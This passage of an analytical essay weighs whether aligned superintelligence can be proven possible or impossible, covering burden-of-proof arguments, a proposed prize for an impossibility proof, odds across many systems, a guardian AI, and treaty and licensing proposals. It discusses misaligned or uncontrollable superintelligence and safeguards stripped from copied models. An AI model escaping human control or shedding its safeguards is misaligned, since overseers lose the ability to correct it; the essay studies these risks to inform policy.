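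For a theorist, the burden of proof is the same on both sides. Anyone who claims that an aligned superintelligence can exist needs grounds for it, such as the argument from human minds, and anyone who claims that none can exist has to rule out every design. Someone who considers the question open has nothing to prove. Yampolskiy wants researchers to show that the problem is solvable before they spend resources on it, ideally with a constructive proof. But a constructive proof would amount to a solution, so researchers would have to solve the problem before spending resources on it.

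A company about to switch on a superintelligence would be putting other people at risk, so it should have to show that the system is safe. Similarly, a drug company can't sell a pill just because nobody has proved it harmful. A proof that safe drugs exist wouldn't be enough either, because the company needs evidence about that particular pill. Yampolskiy is therefore right to put the burden of proof on builders, even if all his impossibility arguments fail.

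The forum post *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* tries to use the halting problem to show that the burden of proof falls on the builder. Its author accepts that people can build a reliable calculator, although no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like one. But because predictability is not guaranteed, the author wants AI researchers to show at least that their system will not use arbitrary programs. This is the wrong requirement, because an interpreter that skips every instruction to open a safe can run arbitrary programs, and the safe provably stays shut. One reader replied that he, like most people in the field, had given up on guarantees of safety long ago.

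Even without guarantees, builders need to know how much evidence is enough. Yampolskiy demands 100% safety because he thinks partial safety means nothing when humanity's existence is at stake. Nobody could meet that standard because, as he acknowledges, even a carefully checked proof may contain a mistake. A realistic standard would still have to be very high. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, a 0.1% chance of misalignment means about 8 million expected deaths.

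### A prize for an impossibility proof

The 2023 forum thread began with a proposal to award a $10 million prize for a proof that alignment is impossible. Its author had in mind the Manhattan Project, whose physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If they had found that it would, he argued, governments would have had a strong reason to prevent anyone from testing one.

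He wanted the proof mainly for its effect on politics. He imagined a senator confronting a chief executive with the fact that nobody could ever guarantee human control, and an expert telling Xi Jinping that the Communist Party would eventually lose power to machines. The prize would cost nothing if nobody found a proof, and the attempts might still teach researchers something about alignment. When a reader asked, he agreed that the prize should also be open to a proof that alignment is possible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, also thought an impossibility result would help people coordinate, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI.

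One reader predicted that the chief executive would say the proof's assumptions don't apply to the company's system. This is a strong objection, because a theorem needs exact definitions of AGI and alignment, and a company can dispute both. Another reader recalled Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's proof that, under very demanding conditions, supply and demand can balance in every market at once. Some people took the proof as support for free markets, while others dismissed the idea because of the conditions.

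A narrower theorem might have more effect than a general one. If somebody proved that a particular training method can't produce an aligned superintelligence, companies using that method could hardly dismiss the proof as irrelevant. They could switch to another method, but they would at least have stopped using the dangerous one.

The other main objection was that few developers would wait for certainty anyway. The commenter who wanted "one aligned AI" thought nearly every disaster scenario involves somebody launching an AGI without a proof that it is safe. In the commenter's view, persuading the world to insist on such a proof would solve most of the political problem, whether or not the proof could exist. About two years later, the thread's author accepted much of this but still thought an impossibility proof would be useful, because companies could then no longer promise that their systems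 were safe.

### One aligned system among many

One aligned superintelligence is enough to refute the non-existence claim, but keeping people safe may require every superintelligence that anyone builds to be aligned. If each of 1,000 independent systems has a 99.9% chance of being aligned, the chance that all of them are is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Developers would have to reduce each system's chance of misalignment from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000 to raise that figure to 99%.

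Real systems would not be fully independent. If all 1,000 were copies of one model, the chance that all were aligned would be close to 99.9%, but a hidden flaw would affect every copy.

Dustin Juliano, another writer whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that this "global control problem" has no solution. Even if someone proves a program safe, somebody else can copy it, remove the safeguards and distribute the result so widely that nobody can recall it. This is a good reason not to rely on one safe program. But if someone can prevent the distribution or stop the altered copies from running, as Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking hardware is meant to do, the argument doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable.

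Perhaps the first aligned superintelligence could restrain the others, like the guardian that Hänni imagines. Even if it stopped only 99% of misaligned systems before they did serious harm, the chance that at least one of 1,000 systems got through would fall from 63% to about 1%, given the figures above.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives reasons to doubt that defence would work so well. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper to carry out than to prevent. Attackers may also strike before defences are ready, even where defenders would eventually win. A guardian with a long head start might overcome these problems, but it would need enormous power. Scher and colleagues warn that an aligned superintelligence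 could give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly one to ten people. Even a guardian perfectly aligned with those people could therefore be disastrous for everyone else.

Governments could do the restraining instead. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs, track AI chips and restrict some research. The treaty wouldn't require an aligned superintelligence, but they think it would have to work everywhere, because anyone who built a superintelligence would threaten everyone.

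### What current proposals ask for

Scher and colleagues would lift the ban once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed on methods that work. They also want controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. None of these conditions requires a mathematical proof, so they could still be met if somebody proved only that certainty about alignment was unattainable. A proof that no aligned design exists would make the ban permanent, at least for the systems it covered.

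The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

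In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* repeated the condition but changed "will be done" to "can be done". If scientists agreed that one design was safe, they would have shown that superintelligence can be built safely, but not that it will be, because another developer might prefer a faster or cheaper design.

The strictest wording is in *Statement* by Aguirre (2026), the institute's president, who called on governments to make AI companies "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe" before development and again before release. If "guarantee" means a proof, proving the unknowability claim would turn this licensing system into a ban on superintelligence. If it means strong evidence backed by legal liability, which Aguirre also wants, the effect would be much smaller. The no-general-test claim is also most relevant to licensing, because officials would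 have to judge systems that other people had designed. But they could require applicants to supply the evidence and refuse a licence to anyone who couldn't, even if this sometimes meant rejecting a safe system.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Their *People must remain in control of the future* suggests requiring developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first test would be whether people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman don't define "sufficient", and they accept that applying the standards will require judgement. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that Anthropic's chief executive,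 Dario Amodei, called the same day for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

An impossibility proof would affect these step-by-step proposals less than it would affect a demand for a guarantee. Developers could still show that they can monitor the next model, even if nobody could align a system at the physical limit of intelligence. A proof that covered every superintelligence would matter more, because Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build one than surrender humanity's control over its future.

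A working construction wouldn't automatically remove OpenAI's limits either. Altman and Brockman write that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Like Yampolskiy, they distinguish an AI that treats people well from one that people control, but they expect the limits to rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).
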